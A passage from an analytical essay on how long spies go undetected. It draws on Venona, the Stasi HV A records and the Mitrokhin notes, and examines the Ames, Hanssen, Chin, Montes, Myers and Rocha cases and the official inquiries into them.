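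Grimes acknowledged that using exposed cases might make p too high, but he argued that his generous head counts more than made up for it. For instance, he counted the entire staff of the NSA, though far fewer people would have known about PRISM. A larger N in the known cases does produce a smaller p, but Grimes also used very large head counts for the theories he was testing, which makes a leak look more likely. Hagen suggests that a moon hoax might have needed only a few hundred people who knew the truth. With 400 people and Grimes's leak rate, the secret would have a 92 percent chance of lasting 50 years. Grimes's calculation therefore adds little to the plentiful other evidence that the landings happened.

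His leak rate is no use for moles, whose discovery rates have to be estimated from mole cases. Applied to one person, it gives an average wait of about 245,000 years before exposure, and even his highest value gives about 4,000. The rate measures how often someone in a large organization reveals a shared secret. A mole has no colleagues who share the secret, but can be exposed through copied papers, meetings with a handler, unexplained spending or a foreign service's files.

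### Intercepted messages: Venona

If an archive opens after the spying is over, researchers can use it to count the spies, because it lists them whether or not they were caught.

The earliest large one is Venona, the American project that began in 1943 to decrypt Soviet intelligence telegrams, most of them from the 1940s. The government published the results in 1995. In the decrypted telegrams, the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 American citizens and residents who had secret relationships with Soviet intelligence. They matched 171 to real names, but the other 178, just over half, were still known only by their cover names.

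Not all of the 178 were undetected spies. Some may have been caught under their own names without anyone making the connection, one person could have had two cover names, and not everyone with a cover name was a mole in a government office. But the count also leaves out any spy mentioned only in messages the codebreakers did not read. They recovered at least some of the text in about half of the messages that Soviet state security exchanged between New York and Moscow in 1944, but in under 2 percent of those from 1942 or 1945.

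The government seldom tried the spies it identified, partly because it didn't want to reveal the codebreaking in court. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets information about the atomic bomb in 1944. Venona led the FBI to him, and agents questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing and prosecutors never charged him. The public learned about him only in the mid-1990s. By the usual rule, his detection latency is about 50 years, even though the FBI identified him after seven.

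### The Stasi's agents in West Germany

The East German files come closer to a full count. The HV A belonged to the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi. According to Müller-Enbergs, it had 1,553 West German agents in 1988, the year before the Berlin Wall fell. He sorts them by the decade in which the HV A first registered them:

| Registered in | Agents still on the books in 1988 | Share |
|---|---|---|
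| 1950s | Nearly 80 | 5% |
| 1960s | About 220 | 14% |
| 1970s | About 450 | 29% |
| 1980s | Just over 800 | 52% |

About half had been working in secret for roughly ten years. These careers were unfinished, and most of the agents would presumably have carried on if East Germany had survived. A count on a single date also over-represents long careers, since an agent who serves for thirty years is far more likely to be in place on that date than one who serves for one. The table therefore doesn't show how long an agent typically goes undetected.

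The shares in the table put a rough upper limit on the discovery rate. If the HV A recruited at a steady pace and agents left at a constant rate, the shares imply that between 8 and 10 percent left each year. Those departures include retirements, deaths and agents whom the HV A dropped, so West German counterintelligence must have been finding a smaller share than that. The HV A's staff tripled between 1972 and 1989, so recruitment probably grew too, which would make the true departure rate even lower. The main doubt is whether all the listed agents were still active. If the HV A was slow to close old files, the careers look longer than they were.

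Over forty years the HV A had about 6,000 agents from West Germany and West Berlin, a figure that Stasi-Mediathek, the online archive of Stasi records, describes as an extrapolation. If it is right, about a quarter of these agents were still in place at the end, and the other 4,400 or so had already stopped. The totals do not show how many of those 4,400 were arrested before 1990, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of agents West Germany caught by its own efforts.

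German prosecutions after reunification show how much a list of convictions can miss. By April 1998 prosecutors had opened investigations into the 1,553 agents and had dropped 1,134 of the cases, or 73 percent, because they found no grounds for suspicion or too little evidence. The courts had convicted 181 people, only 62 of whom received prison sentences of two years or more. A database of convicted spies would therefore contain only 12 percent of the people in the count, even though the sponsoring state had collapsed, prosecutors had some of its records and many of its former officers were available as witnesses. Some of the people whose cases were dropped, however, may have done little or nothing.

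Investigators had to identify agents from two sets of records, because the HV A destroyed nearly all its case files between late 1989 and June 1990. About 100 lorryloads are said to have gone to a paper mill. One set is Rosenholz, a microfilm of the HV A's card indexes from January 1988, which West Germany's domestic intelligence service consulted in Washington. The other is SIRA, a database of the information that agents delivered. A SIRA entry usually gives the source's registration number, which a Rosenholz card may link to a name. SIRA also records deliveries over time, so it can show when an agent was active as well as when they were recruited.

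SIRA and Rosenholz are both incomplete. The most important part of SIRA, which covers political and military intelligence, identifies the source in only about 75 percent of its entries. That part is almost complete from 1969 to 1987, but only 2,441 of perhaps 25,000 entries survive for the last two years. Rosenholz has 290,260 cards on individuals, most of whom were never agents. It leaves out anyone recruited after the cards were filmed in January 1988, and some entries on the cards are illegible, according to Müller-Enbergs.

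Even so, the surviving records probably cover most of the HV A's important sources up to 1987. They don't cover all East German spies, because other parts of the Stasi had about as many West German agents as the HV A did, and the East German defence ministry had its own intelligence service.

The files can also lead historians to overestimate infiltration. The historian Hubertus Knabe argued from the large number of individual cases that the Stasi had infiltrated West Germany so deeply that the country's history needed rewriting. Müller-Enbergs rejects this, citing Georg Herbstritt's 2007 study of West Germans who worked for the Stasi, which also disputes it. Many of the 1,553 were not moles in government. Among the HV A's most valuable sources, those inside the institutions it was targeting, 39 percent worked on science and technology and only 13 percent on military and security bodies.

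### Mitrokhin's notes and Melita Norwood

Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist in the KGB's foreign intelligence branch, secretly took notes from its files for about twelve years until he retired in 1984. He brought them to the British in 1992, and the historian Christopher Andrew published a book based on them in 1999. According to most accounts, Mitrokhin was the source who led the FBI to Robert Lipka.

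The book also exposed Melita Norwood, a secretary at the British Non-Ferrous Metals Research Association, which did research for Britain's atomic bomb project. According to the usual account, Soviet intelligence recruited her in 1937 and she passed documents until she retired in 1972. MI5 had suspected her in the 1960s but never questioned her. She was 87 when newspapers named her in September 1999, and the government decided not to prosecute her. Her detection latency was about 62 years, longer than Rocha's, and her active period was about 35 years.

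Norwood would be missing from any list of British spies compiled before 1999, and she is still missing from any list of convictions. No statistical correction could have predicted her case from those already known.

Mitrokhin's notes are less useful for counting agents than the East German files. He could copy only what he had time to read and thought important, and the British received his notes rather than the original documents. The notes contain nothing on agents the KGB recruited after he retired, and little on those of the GRU, which kept its own files. Andrew's book describes only some of the cases and identifies some agents only by cover name, so readers cannot work out what share of the KGB's agents had escaped detection.

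## The official inquiries into Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen

The Ames and Hanssen cases produced some of the most detailed public accounts of how a service searches for a mole and fails to find him. The CIA Inspector General investigated the Ames case in 1994 with a team of 12, who interviewed over 300 people, including Ames, and read about 45,000 pages. Their report is more than 450 pages long, but the public version is a short abstract. Both intelligence committees of Congress also reported on Ames that year. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) examines the FBI's part in the search for Ames. For its review of the Hanssen case, the same office interviewed more than 200 people and read 368,000 pages.

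None of these inquiries compared the two spies with loyal employees who showed the same signs. Anyone who reviews a known traitor's career will find warnings, but an honest colleague's career might contain them too. The CIA Inspector General acknowledged that heavy drinking cannot predict espionage, because so many Americans drink too much and so few become spies.

The search for Ames incidentally produced some material for a comparison. In 1988, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA investigated another officer in its Soviet division who had known about some of the lost cases, had trouble with polygraph tests and was spending far more than a CIA salary. The money came from a spouse's inheritance. That same year, an investigator checked 90 employees of a different CIA office and found ten suspects, but reported that "there are so many problem personalities...that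 no one stands out."

### The losses of 1985 and 1986

The CIA began to sense trouble in May 1985, when Moscow suddenly recalled a CIA source. Between September and the following January, the agency learned that the Soviets had arrested three more sources, all among its most important at the time. The Soviets later executed all three. By autumn 1986, the CIA knew of as many as 30 CIA and FBI operations that had run into difficulty or been broken up by the Soviets. In January 1987, the head of counterintelligence in the Soviet division wrote that he knew of no remaining Soviet case that was "producing anything worthwhile."

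Estimates of the losses vary because some counts include people who were helping the CIA without being fully recruited, and cases that were only showing signs of trouble. A narrower count from mid-1988 covered 16 recruited sources. Edward Lee Howard had certainly known about three of them, might have known about another seven, and could not have known about the other six.

The speed of the arrests also misled the CIA. Its counterintelligence officers believed if the KGB had a mole, it would protect him by waiting to arrest most of the people he had betrayed. Ames's handlers later told him that they regretted the danger the arrests had put him in, but that their political leaders had felt they had little choice.

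### The search for the cause

At first the CIA considered three explanations for the losses. The sources or their case officers might have been careless, the KGB might have been reading CIA communications or have got into the CIA's Moscow station, or there might be a mole. In late 1985 the CIA tested its communications to see whether the KGB would react, and saw no response. William Casey, the CIA's director, asked a senior official to review the lost cases. The official wrote a nine- or ten-page memorandum blaming each loss on problems in that particular case. Such problems could have explained any one loss, but they were a poor explanation for so many at once.

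In November 1985 the CIA's most senior counterintelligence officer told the Senate committee, "We have never found a real 'mole' in CIA." The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of Investigation* (1994) quotes this statement and notes that Ames had by then betrayed the CIA's most valuable Soviet sources.

In January 1986 the Soviet division sharply limited who knew about its new cases, and those cases seemed to survive. Some officers later concluded that whatever had caused the losses had stopped. But Ames had started full-time Italian lessons in October 1985 and left for Rome in July 1986, so the new cases may have survived partly because he could no longer learn about them.

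The CIA did not set up a dedicated team until October 1986. It had four members, including two officers back from retirement. All four knew intelligence operations well, but the CIA had not asked for anyone trained in criminal or financial investigation. The team looked for common features in the lost cases, but did not draw up a formal list of suspects or thoroughly study the cases that had survived.

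The FBI formed its own team of six after learning that the Soviets had arrested its two best sources. The team found that as many as 250 people in the FBI's Washington field office alone had probably known about the two sources, but it investigated none of these people. In September 1987 it reported that it had found no evidence of a current mole in the FBI, without mentioning that it had done essentially nothing to look for one among the staff.

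The CIA team spent much of 1987 on a false lead. Clayton Lonetree, a Marine who had guarded the American embassy in Moscow, had confessed to a relationship with the KGB, and another guard said that Lonetree had let Soviet officers into the building, which could have given the KGB access to CIA records. The second guard withdrew his story, and by the end of August most of the team thought the lead was worthless. In September Ames wrote to the KGB from Rome that the Lonetree affair would draw attention away from him.

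The KGB was also trying to protect Ames. It forced sources it had already arrested to contact Americans as though they were still free. In June 1988 one of its officers told the CIA that five of the lost cases had failed because of poor tradecraft. CIA officers disagreed about whether to believe him and spent much of the next two years analysing what he said.

The search nearly stopped between 1988 and 1990. The CIA absorbed its small team into a new Counterintelligence Center, and setting up the center took much of the team's time. One investigator was responsible for both the lost cases and the office with 90 employees. The FBI had disbanded its own team, and the two agencies held their last joint meeting on the losses in December 1988.

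In November 1989 a CIA employee who knew Ames well reported that he was living beyond his means. By January 1990 the investigator had found three cash transactions totaling about $50,000 and no recorded mortgage on Ames's house. He then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he returned, the CIA sent him abroad to question a source about the office with 90 employees, and then to Berlin to find out what newly opened East German files contained. In August 1990 a defector said that the KGB had recruited a CIA officer in the 1970s, and the CIA and FBI spent more than a year on that lead before deciding it was unreliable.

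In 1991 the CIA and FBI each assigned two people to a joint unit. By August it had a list of 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost cases, and had picked out 29 for special attention. Ames was on every member's list, but some members suspected other employees more. In October a CIA officer abroad reported that a KGB source had described a mole. This diverted the unit until officers at headquarters concluded that their colleague had probably invented the story to help his career or make money.

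The unit began examining Ames's finances in the spring of 1992. Credit card companies reported in June that he and his wife were charging as much as $30,000 a month. In August a member of the unit compared the dates of Ames's bank deposits with those of his 1985 and 1986 meetings with Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat in Washington. Ames had usually deposited large amounts of cash on the business day after a meeting. By October the unit was fairly sure that he was the mole.

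Even so, its final report in March 1993 did not name him as the leading suspect. It concluded that the KGB had almost certainly had a mole in the CIA since 1985, and listed about 40 employees with access to the lost cases, including Ames. The FBI squad assigned to investigate the unit's suspects had expected a list a year earlier, and by then most of its members had returned to their home offices. The FBI had to assemble a new team, which opened an intensive investigation of Ames.

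The financial evidence had made Ames the chief suspect, but the FBI was not certain until September 1993, when it found a torn note in his household rubbish about a planned meeting in Bogotá. In October it searched his house and found messages to his handlers, some of them on his computer. The FBI hoped to catch him passing secrets, but he was due to travel to Moscow on CIA business in February 1994, so it arrested him before he left.

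### What people had noticed about Ames

Many people had noticed something wrong with Ames over the years. The following signs come mainly from the Senate committee's account.

| Sign | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Drunkenness at official events, from 1973 | CIA security staff, then supervisors in Mexico City and Rome | Gave him one counselling session and some oral warnings, but no official reprimand |
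| More than 14 meetings with Chuvakhin in 1985 and 1986, many of them unreported | The FBI, which asked the CIA for the missing reports | Neither agency pursued the matter when Ames failed to send them |
| Signs of deception in his May 1986 polygraph test, when asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him | The examiner and the examiner's supervisors | Accepted his explanation and passed him |
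| Heavy spending in Rome | Colleagues and the security officer there | Told the senior CIA officer in Rome, but most people believed that his wife's family was rich |
| Purchase of a $540,000 house in cash in 1989 | A colleague who knew that his wife's family was not rich | Told the Counterintelligence Center, which started a financial inquiry but repeatedly set it aside |

Ames explained his reaction in the 1986 polygraph test by saying that he had helped recruit foreigners himself and worried that the Soviets might approach him in Rome. FBI specialists who studied the charts in 1993 thought he had also reacted to questions about revealing secrets.

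The CIA gave Ames another polygraph test in April 1991. It had just completed a thorough background check, in which one former colleague said he would not be surprised if Ames were a spy, then took the remark back. The results of the check reached the Office of Security on the day of the test, too late for the examiner to use them. Ames showed signs of deception about contacts with foreigners. The examiner stopped the test as incomplete, and four days later Ames passed with a different examiner.

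Some evidence seemed to support Ames's story. He had borrowed $25,000 towards a new Jaguar, which made the purchase look less suspicious. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, based on very limited information, that his wife's family was prominent and had once given away land worth several million dollars. The CIA put its inquiry on hold because of that report and the polygraph result.

### What the FBI failed to record about Hanssen

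Hanssen's official record left out much of his misconduct. As an analyst of Soviet intelligence in the late 1980s, he revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was questioning. Colleagues decided they could not trust him and tried to limit what he saw. A supervisor heard about the incident but made no record of it.

Hanssen became a unit chief in 1992 and kept breaking the rules. He hacked into the computers of colleagues and supervisors, then reported it himself as though he had been demonstrating a security flaw, and nobody questioned him. He also told British intelligence about an FBI investigation that his managers had decided not to share with it. Later, FBI technicians found that he had tried to install password-breaking software on his office computer. He said he needed it to connect a colour printer. The technicians reported this to the security manager, but nobody recorded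 it in his personnel or security file.

In 25 years the FBI reinvestigated Hanssen's background only once, in 1996. The investigators interviewed mainly people he had suggested. They did not interview him and had no access to his credit reports or personnel file. The FBI later conceded that the investigators had left several warning signs unresolved. It never gave him a polygraph test or asked him to disclose his finances. He kept some of the KGB's money in a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters.

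Hanssen's brother-in-law warned a supervisor about him in 1990, but the warning went no further, partly because the FBI had no rule requiring the supervisor to pass it on and no office that collected such reports. The two men later remembered their conversation very differently, so it is hard to know how clear the warning was. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General concluded that it was clear enough to deserve some follow-up.

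In 1995 the FBI made Hanssen its liaison to a State Department office that deals with foreign embassies. The work took no more than a few hours a day. In six years, nobody at either agency supervised him or wrote him a performance evaluation. He still had a computer connected to the FBI's case files, which he used to follow the search that eventually identified him as the mole.

A list of everyone with access to the betrayed information might have led to Hanssen, but the FBI could not make a reliable one. Its staff shared secrets too freely and kept poor track of documents, so the 1986 team had not been able to work out who knew about the two KGB officers. In its search for the mole, the FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer and did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees.

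Hanssen's long break from spying in the 1990s probably also helped him avoid detection, because it covered most of the period when the FBI was searching hardest.

### How the CIA and FBI failed

Much of the evidence against Ames was in separate files. FBI headquarters had no record of his unreported meetings with Chuvakhin, so a member of the joint unit who looked there around the end of 1991 found nothing. The records were in the FBI's Washington field office, where nobody from the FBI checked until well into 1992. His banks had his deposit records. According to the Justice Department's Inspector General, investigators could have matched the meetings to the deposits in 1987 or 1988, at least four years before anyone did. The CIA also told the FBI nothing about its suspicions of Ames before mid-1991, although the two agencies had agreed in 1988 to share such information promptly.

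Neither agency had a senior official whose job was to find out whether it had a mole. The FBI's directors knew little about the losses. The members of the joint unit were never sure whether they were supposed to write a study or investigate suspects, so some wrote and others investigated. Several CIA managers said they had not pressed for progress because they were possible suspects themselves and did not want to appear to interfere. The CIA Inspector General rejected this excuse because the managers could have given the job to a senior officer who was not on the suspect list.

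The inquiries disagree about how much senior managers were to blame. The CIA Inspector General faulted them for paying too little attention, while the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence found that the investigators had failed to tell them about important leads. Both criticisms could be fair. The CIA kept the investigative team small so that a mole would be less likely to hear of the search, but this also made the search easier for managers to forget.

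The CIA Inspector General recommended holding 23 current and former officials accountable in the Ames case. The director, James Woolsey, sent letters of reprimand to 11, seven of whom had already retired. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this response seriously inadequate.

Both agencies relied on trust where they could have checked. In the late 1970s the CIA introduced random searches of people leaving its buildings, but soon dropped them because staff found them inconvenient. In June 1985 Ames walked out with five to seven pounds of secret messages in plastic bags. The reaction against James Angleton, who had run an earlier mole hunt, had also weakened CIA counterintelligence.

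Both spies later said stronger checks would have deterred them. Hanssen thought having to disclose his finances would have been the most effective. Ames said he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a polygraph test the following year. Their word is weak evidence, and Ames passed that test and another one. After Ames's arrest, FBI counterintelligence managers asked for random polygraph tests, but senior officials refused, largely because they feared false positives. The FBI introduced such tests after Hanssen's arrest, but Ames's results give little reason to think they would have caught Hanssen earlier.

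Both agencies also moved poor performers into sensitive jobs. Ames did badly in Mexico City, but a former supervisor got him a post in the Soviet division in 1983 that gave him access to its operations worldwide. When he returned from Rome in 1989, he got another post in the division even though its head did not want him. A year later the division moved him to the Counterintelligence Center, where he could see information on nearly all American double agents. Hanssen was sent to the State Department because he was a poor manager, but he kept his access to the FBI's files. In each case a supervisor got rid of a difficult employee without reducing the damage he could do as a spy.

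### Hindsight

Some of the signs that Ames was a spy were much stronger than others, although the case against him looked obvious once he had confessed. If one in five of the 40 people with the broadest access drank heavily, a search for heavy drinkers would have turned up Ames and seven innocent colleagues. Sudden wealth was rarer, but it could also be innocent, as it was for the officer whose spouse had inherited money. It is much harder to think of an innocent reason for repeatedly depositing thousands of dollars in cash just after meeting a Soviet diplomat.

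Investigators could have found that pattern without knowing that Ames was guilty. They would have had to request bank records for perhaps 40 people, most or all of them innocent, and compare them with the FBI's records of contacts with Soviet officials. This would have been slow and intrusive, but Ames's banks supplied the crucial records within about two months in 1992. CIA security officials could have requested them earlier, but later said they had not known they had the legal power to do so.

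A determined search that began in 1987 might therefore have found Ames four or five years sooner. The CIA Inspector General more cautiously estimates at least two years, counting only the delay in the financial inquiry after the 1989 tip. A faster search could have protected some of the people and operations Ames betrayed later, but even the fastest would have come too late to prevent the worst damage, because he named the most important sources in June 1985.

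The inquiries are less fair about some of the false leads. In 1990 a defector's report of a KGB recruit in the Soviet division could reasonably have seemed more urgent than a colleague's expensive house. The CIA's mistake was having only one investigator available, who had to drop one lead to follow the other.

### Whether Hanssen was a master spy

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that Hanssen went undetected for more than 20 years because the FBI's security was poor, and "not because he was a 'master spy.'" Plenty of evidence supports this. He arranged for an FBI camera to watch a site where he was exchanging packages with the GRU, and he used an FBI telephone line and answering machine to communicate with the KGB. He suggested that the KGB try to recruit his best friend. When he approached a GRU officer in a garage in 1993, he said that he was an FBI agent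 and had worked for the KGB. The Russians complained to the American government, and the FBI investigated but did not identify him.

But Hanssen took some important precautions. He never told the KGB his name, and he left packages at agreed hiding places rather than meeting his handlers. When he volunteered to the KGB in 1985, he did not mention that he had already spied for the GRU. He told investigators that he stopped in 1991 out of guilt, but they were sceptical because the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew that a new mole hunt had begun.

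Some of Hanssen's apparently reckless behavior may have been less risky than it looks. He had spent most of his career in counterintelligence and knew which checks the FBI did not make. Putting the KGB's money in a local bank was safe enough as long as nobody asked about his finances. This does not explain his approach in 1993, which could easily have exposed him.

The inspector general's office was reviewing the FBI's performance, so it paid more attention to the FBI's shortcomings than to Hanssen's skill. The FBI was careless, but Hanssen's anonymity probably protected him from defectors for years.

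The FBI identified Hanssen from information it received in late 2000. The public summary of the inquiry doesn't give the source. According to the usual account, the FBI paid a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for material from the KGB's file, which included a recording of Hanssen's voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints on it. The FBI then offered Hanssen a senior job at headquarters, where it could watch him more closely. He started in January 2001. Five weeks later, two months before he was due to retire, agents arrested him just after he had left a package for the Russians.

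## Chin, Montes, Myers and Rocha: decades of spying for China and Cuba

Bank records did more than anything else to make Ames the chief suspect. They would have been little help in catching Ana Montes, Kendall Myers and Victor Manuel Rocha, who spied for Cuba out of conviction and, as far as anyone has shown, for little or no money. They went undetected for 17, 30 and 50 years, respectively. In *Cuba spent decades recruiting American spies*, former CIA officer de la Torre (2026) attributes much of this to conviction and criticizes Washington for assuming Cuba is too poor to matter. Other possible explanations are that these spies memorized secrets instead of removing documents, that they were good at their jobs, and that they had chosen their side before anyone hired them. Larry Wu-Tai Chin's case is a useful test of these explanations, because China paid him and he still went undetected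 for at least 33 years.

### Larry Chin

Chin's case has no published inquiry like those into Ames and Hanssen, so this outline follows the usual accounts of the investigation and trial. He worked as an interpreter for the American army in China in the 1940s and later for American consulates. Some accounts say Chinese Communists recruited him in the 1940s, but his first betrayal with a reasonably firm date was around 1952. He told the Chinese what he had learned while questioning Chinese prisoners in the Korean War, and received $2,000. At about the same time, he joined the CIA's foreign broadcast service as a translator. Counting from the 1940s instead of 1952 would raise his latency from 33 years to about 40.

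The government had reason to look closely at Chin when he became an American citizen in 1965, and again when he received a higher clearance around 1970. He carried documents home, photographed them and handed the film to a courier in Toronto. Prosecutors estimated that China paid him about $180,000, though some estimates are much higher. He owned rental property and gambled heavily, but nobody seems to have asked where the money came from. The CIA gave him a medal when he retired in 1981.

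The first useful warning came from Yu Qiangsheng, a Chinese intelligence officer who was secretly helping the Americans. In 1982 he reported that China had an agent in American intelligence, and described a trip the agent had made to Beijing. The FBI matched the trip to Chin the following year but did not arrest him until November 1985, by which time Yu was safely out of China. The last two years of Chin's latency were therefore probably due to the need to protect Yu rather than a failure to find Chin.

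### Ana Montes

Much more is known about Montes, because the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General reviewed over 250,000 pages and interviewed 78 current and former officials. But the account of her motives and methods relies largely on what she said after her arrest, and she was not always believable. She insisted that the Cubans had no part in her move to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), but her lawyer had said during plea negotiations that they chose the agency as a target and helped with her application.

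The FBI vetted Montes in March 1980 for a job at the Justice Department and found nothing wrong. It was probably right, since the Cubans did not recruit her until late 1984. When she joined the DIA in September 1985, the agency did not routinely polygraph applicants, unlike the CIA and NSA. Around that time an official suggested she was disloyal because she opposed American policy in Nicaragua. When an investigator raised this in 1986, she replied that citizens had a right to disagree with their government. The DIA's security staff referred her case to the agency's lawyers and then confirmed her access. Many loyal Americans shared her opinion, so the agency had little to act on. Montes became more careful about expressing her views at work.

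During a routine reinvestigation in 1991, Montes admitted that she had lied about her past when she applied to the DIA. A security reviewer thought she tended to "twist the truth", but the lie was six years old and the agency renewed her access. A few months later she requested her own security file under the Privacy Act. The DIA gave her the investigative material, and she photographed it for the Cubans. She also passed a polygraph before the end of 1994.

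By then she was the DIA's main analyst on Cuba. Every two or three weeks she met a Cuban handler, usually at a restaurant near a Washington metro station. She carried no classified papers out of the building. Guards searched bags at random, and she preferred to memorize what she read and write it down later.

The best chance to catch Montes came in 1996. On 24 February, Cuban fighters shot down two small planes belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group in Miami. The day before, Montes had arranged for American officials to meet a group of retired officers who had just visited Cuba. After the shootdown, a representative of the officers told the press that Washington shared the blame. A colleague thought that Cuban intelligence had arranged this sequence to influence public opinion, and that Montes had helped. He had also heard that she took a phone call while working at the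 Pentagon after the attack, became agitated and left early. He reported his concerns in April.

A DIA investigator interviewed Montes in November, seven months later. She relaxed when she realized the questions were about the shootdown, and other witnesses supported her answers. The investigator could not substantiate the colleague's allegation. It was correct, but part of his evidence was secondhand and the rest was compatible with her job, which included arranging meetings about Cuba. A separate routine review of her clearance at the same time raised no concerns. In May 1997 the DIA gave her access to another highly restricted programme. She also received a certificate of distinction from the director of central intelligence, one of the highest awards in American intelligence.

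Meanwhile, the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in the government. By April 1998 investigators knew that the agent had probably travelled to Guantánamo, the American naval base in Cuba, but they thought he or she most likely worked for the CIA. They looked for passenger records and learned that the Air Force command responsible for the flights destroyed them after six months. The FBI worked through one lead at a time and had not yet reached the Defense Department. The DIA had a colleague's complaint about its Cuba analyst, and the FBI had clues to a Cuban agent, but nobody had connected the two.

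The released review has a section on how this changed, but almost nothing in it is legible except the heading, "Serendipity." According to the usual account, an NSA employee frustrated with the FBI's progress told DIA investigators about the search in September 2000. One of them, Scott Carmichael, had interviewed Montes in 1996 and recognized her name when it turned up in a check of computer and travel records. A Defense Department counterintelligence official later said, "we got lucky." The inspector general's office concluded that the agencies' reluctance to share information had helped Montes continue spying for a number of years.

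The FBI watched Montes for most of a year, hoping she would lead it to other agents. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, she was about to join a team supporting the war in Afghanistan, and the DIA's director refused to wait any longer. FBI agents arrested her at work on 21 September.

### Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers

Kendall Myers began teaching at the State Department's training institute in 1977. In December 1978 he visited Cuba at the invitation of a Cuban official and wrote in his diary of his affinity for Fidel Castro. The official was an intelligence officer, according to the Justice Department's 2010 announcement of Myers's life sentence. In 1979 the officer visited Myers in South Dakota and recruited him and Gwendolyn Steingraber, whom Myers later married. The Cubans then told Myers to look for a job at the State Department or the CIA.

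Myers lied repeatedly to background investigators between 1983 and 2007, and received a top-secret clearance in 1985. He usually memorized information or took notes, but he took some documents home. He and his wife passed material to their handlers in several countries, at least once by swapping shopping carts in a grocery store. In 1995 they spent an evening with Castro, according to the Justice Department's *Former State Department Official and Wife Arrested for Serving as Illegal Agents*. From 2001 Myers was a senior intelligence analyst for Europe. A check of his work computer showed that in his last 14 months on the job he had opened more than 200 intelligence reports on Cuba, which was hard to explain given his focus on Europe.

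Myers told an undercover FBI source that he feared a supervisor had put him on a watch list. 6abc's *Couple accused of spying for Cuba for 30 years* dates this fear to 1995, but RANE (2009), a risk-analysis firm, places it after a trip to China in 2006. The couple destroyed most of their spying equipment and refused to travel to Mexico to meet their handlers. If the later date is right, the fear fits The Independent's account that Myers had been under investigation for three years before his arrest, though it does not prove that the supervisor had reported anything.

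The FBI approached Myers on his birthday in April 2009, about 18 months after he retired. A man posing as a Cuban officer offered him a cigar and suggested meeting at a hotel, and Myers brought his wife. The couple described their work for Cuba in four recorded meetings, and the FBI arrested them on 4 June. Much of the case relies on their own statements, but investigators also found the diary, a shortwave radio bought with Cuban money, records of trips that matched their story, and Cuban radio messages to one of their handlers. Myers died in prison in March 2026, according to The New York Times' *Kendall Myers* (2026).

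### Victor Manuel Rocha

The Cubans first approached Rocha in 1973, when he was attending a student programme in Chile, according to *Complaint to Revoke Naturalization* (2026), the Justice Department's lawsuit to take away his citizenship. He became a citizen in 1978 and joined the State Department in 1981.

An FBI agent's affidavit in the Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2023) describes false answers that Rocha gave on State Department security forms in 1981, 1991 and 1999. The FBI also interviewed him in May 1994, before he took a White House job with responsibility for Cuba, and he said he had no contacts with Cuban nationals. The government then sent him to the American diplomatic mission in Havana for two years, and later made him ambassador to Bolivia. Four years after he left the State Department, he became an adviser to the military command whose area includes Cuba, a role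 he held until about 2012.

Several warnings have come to light since Rocha's arrest, mainly through interviews by the Associated Press. In 1987 the CIA knew that Castro had a "super mole" in the American government. Some people now suspect that this was Rocha, but Montes was also in place by then. In 2006 a Cuban army officer who had defected told Félix Rodríguez, a former CIA operative, that Rocha was a spy. Rodríguez doubted it but told the CIA, where officials doubted it too. "We all thought it was a smear," he said. Rocha may also have been on a short list of suspects that the FBI received in about 2010.

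The 2006 tip was the most specific of these warnings because the defector named Rocha. Acting on it could have exposed him up to 17 years earlier, though much of the possible damage was already done, since he had left the State Department in 2002. There was also some reason to doubt the tip, because an intelligence service can use a false defector to discredit an opponent. Rocha had made this more plausible by posing as a committed right-winger. He later told an undercover agent that this pose was a "legend" he had created after the Cubans told him to lead a normal life.

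The FBI received new information about Rocha before November 2022 but has not said what it was. An undercover agent then contacted him on WhatsApp, claiming to have a message from his "friends in Havana." Rocha took a roundabout route to their first meeting to check for surveillance. In three recorded meetings, he spoke proudly of working for Cuba for almost 40 years. He said he had always thought he could be exposed only if someone who knew him betrayed him.

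The public evidence consists mostly of those recordings and his guilty plea. Neither shows which secrets he passed or how often, so his active period is unknown. Some former colleagues have reconsidered his diplomacy. In 2002 he warned Bolivians that they would lose American aid if they elected Evo Morales, an ally of Castro, and one colleague now thinks he was deliberately helping Morales. But a loyal ambassador could have made the same blunder.

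### What the spies had in common

None of the proposed explanations fits all four cases well.

| Possible explanation | Chin | Montes | Myers | Rocha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no payment | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| An underrated sponsor | Possibly | Mainly before 1987 | Mainly before 1987 | Mainly before 1987 |
| Memorized secrets | No | Yes | Mostly | Unclear |
| Strong work record | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Yes |
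| Loyalty fixed before hiring | Disputed | Before the DIA, but after her first government job | Before his clearance, but after he began teaching | Yes |

Spies who are paid little are harder to catch through their finances. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General found no credible evidence that Montes received anything like the sums paid to Ames and Hanssen, and she said she would have refused money. A review of her bank account would therefore have found little. But payment exposes a spy only if somebody checks for it, and Chin and Hanssen both kept their foreign income for years without facing serious questions.

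Memorizing secrets has a similar advantage, because a guard can't find them in a bag. Montes is the clearest example, although the evidence for her method is her own account. Rocha told the undercover agent that he memorized things for security, but he was explaining how he remembered a contact's name, so the remark doesn't show how he took secrets from the State Department. Chin, however, removed documents and lasted almost twice as long as Montes.

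The argument that these moles lasted because their sponsor was underrated fits the early years best. Cuba ran double agents against American intelligence from 1978 until a Cuban officer defected in 1987 and exposed them. After that, American agencies considered Cuba's service first-rate, yet Montes lasted another 14 years, Myers another 22 and Rocha another 36. The agencies may have respected Cuban intelligence but assigned too few people to find its agents. It probably mattered more that Cuba's government survived, so its files were never opened as East Germany's were. China was an enemy in Korea when Chin started, so it is hard to call it a minor sponsor then, though American counterintelligence probably focused more on the Soviet Union.

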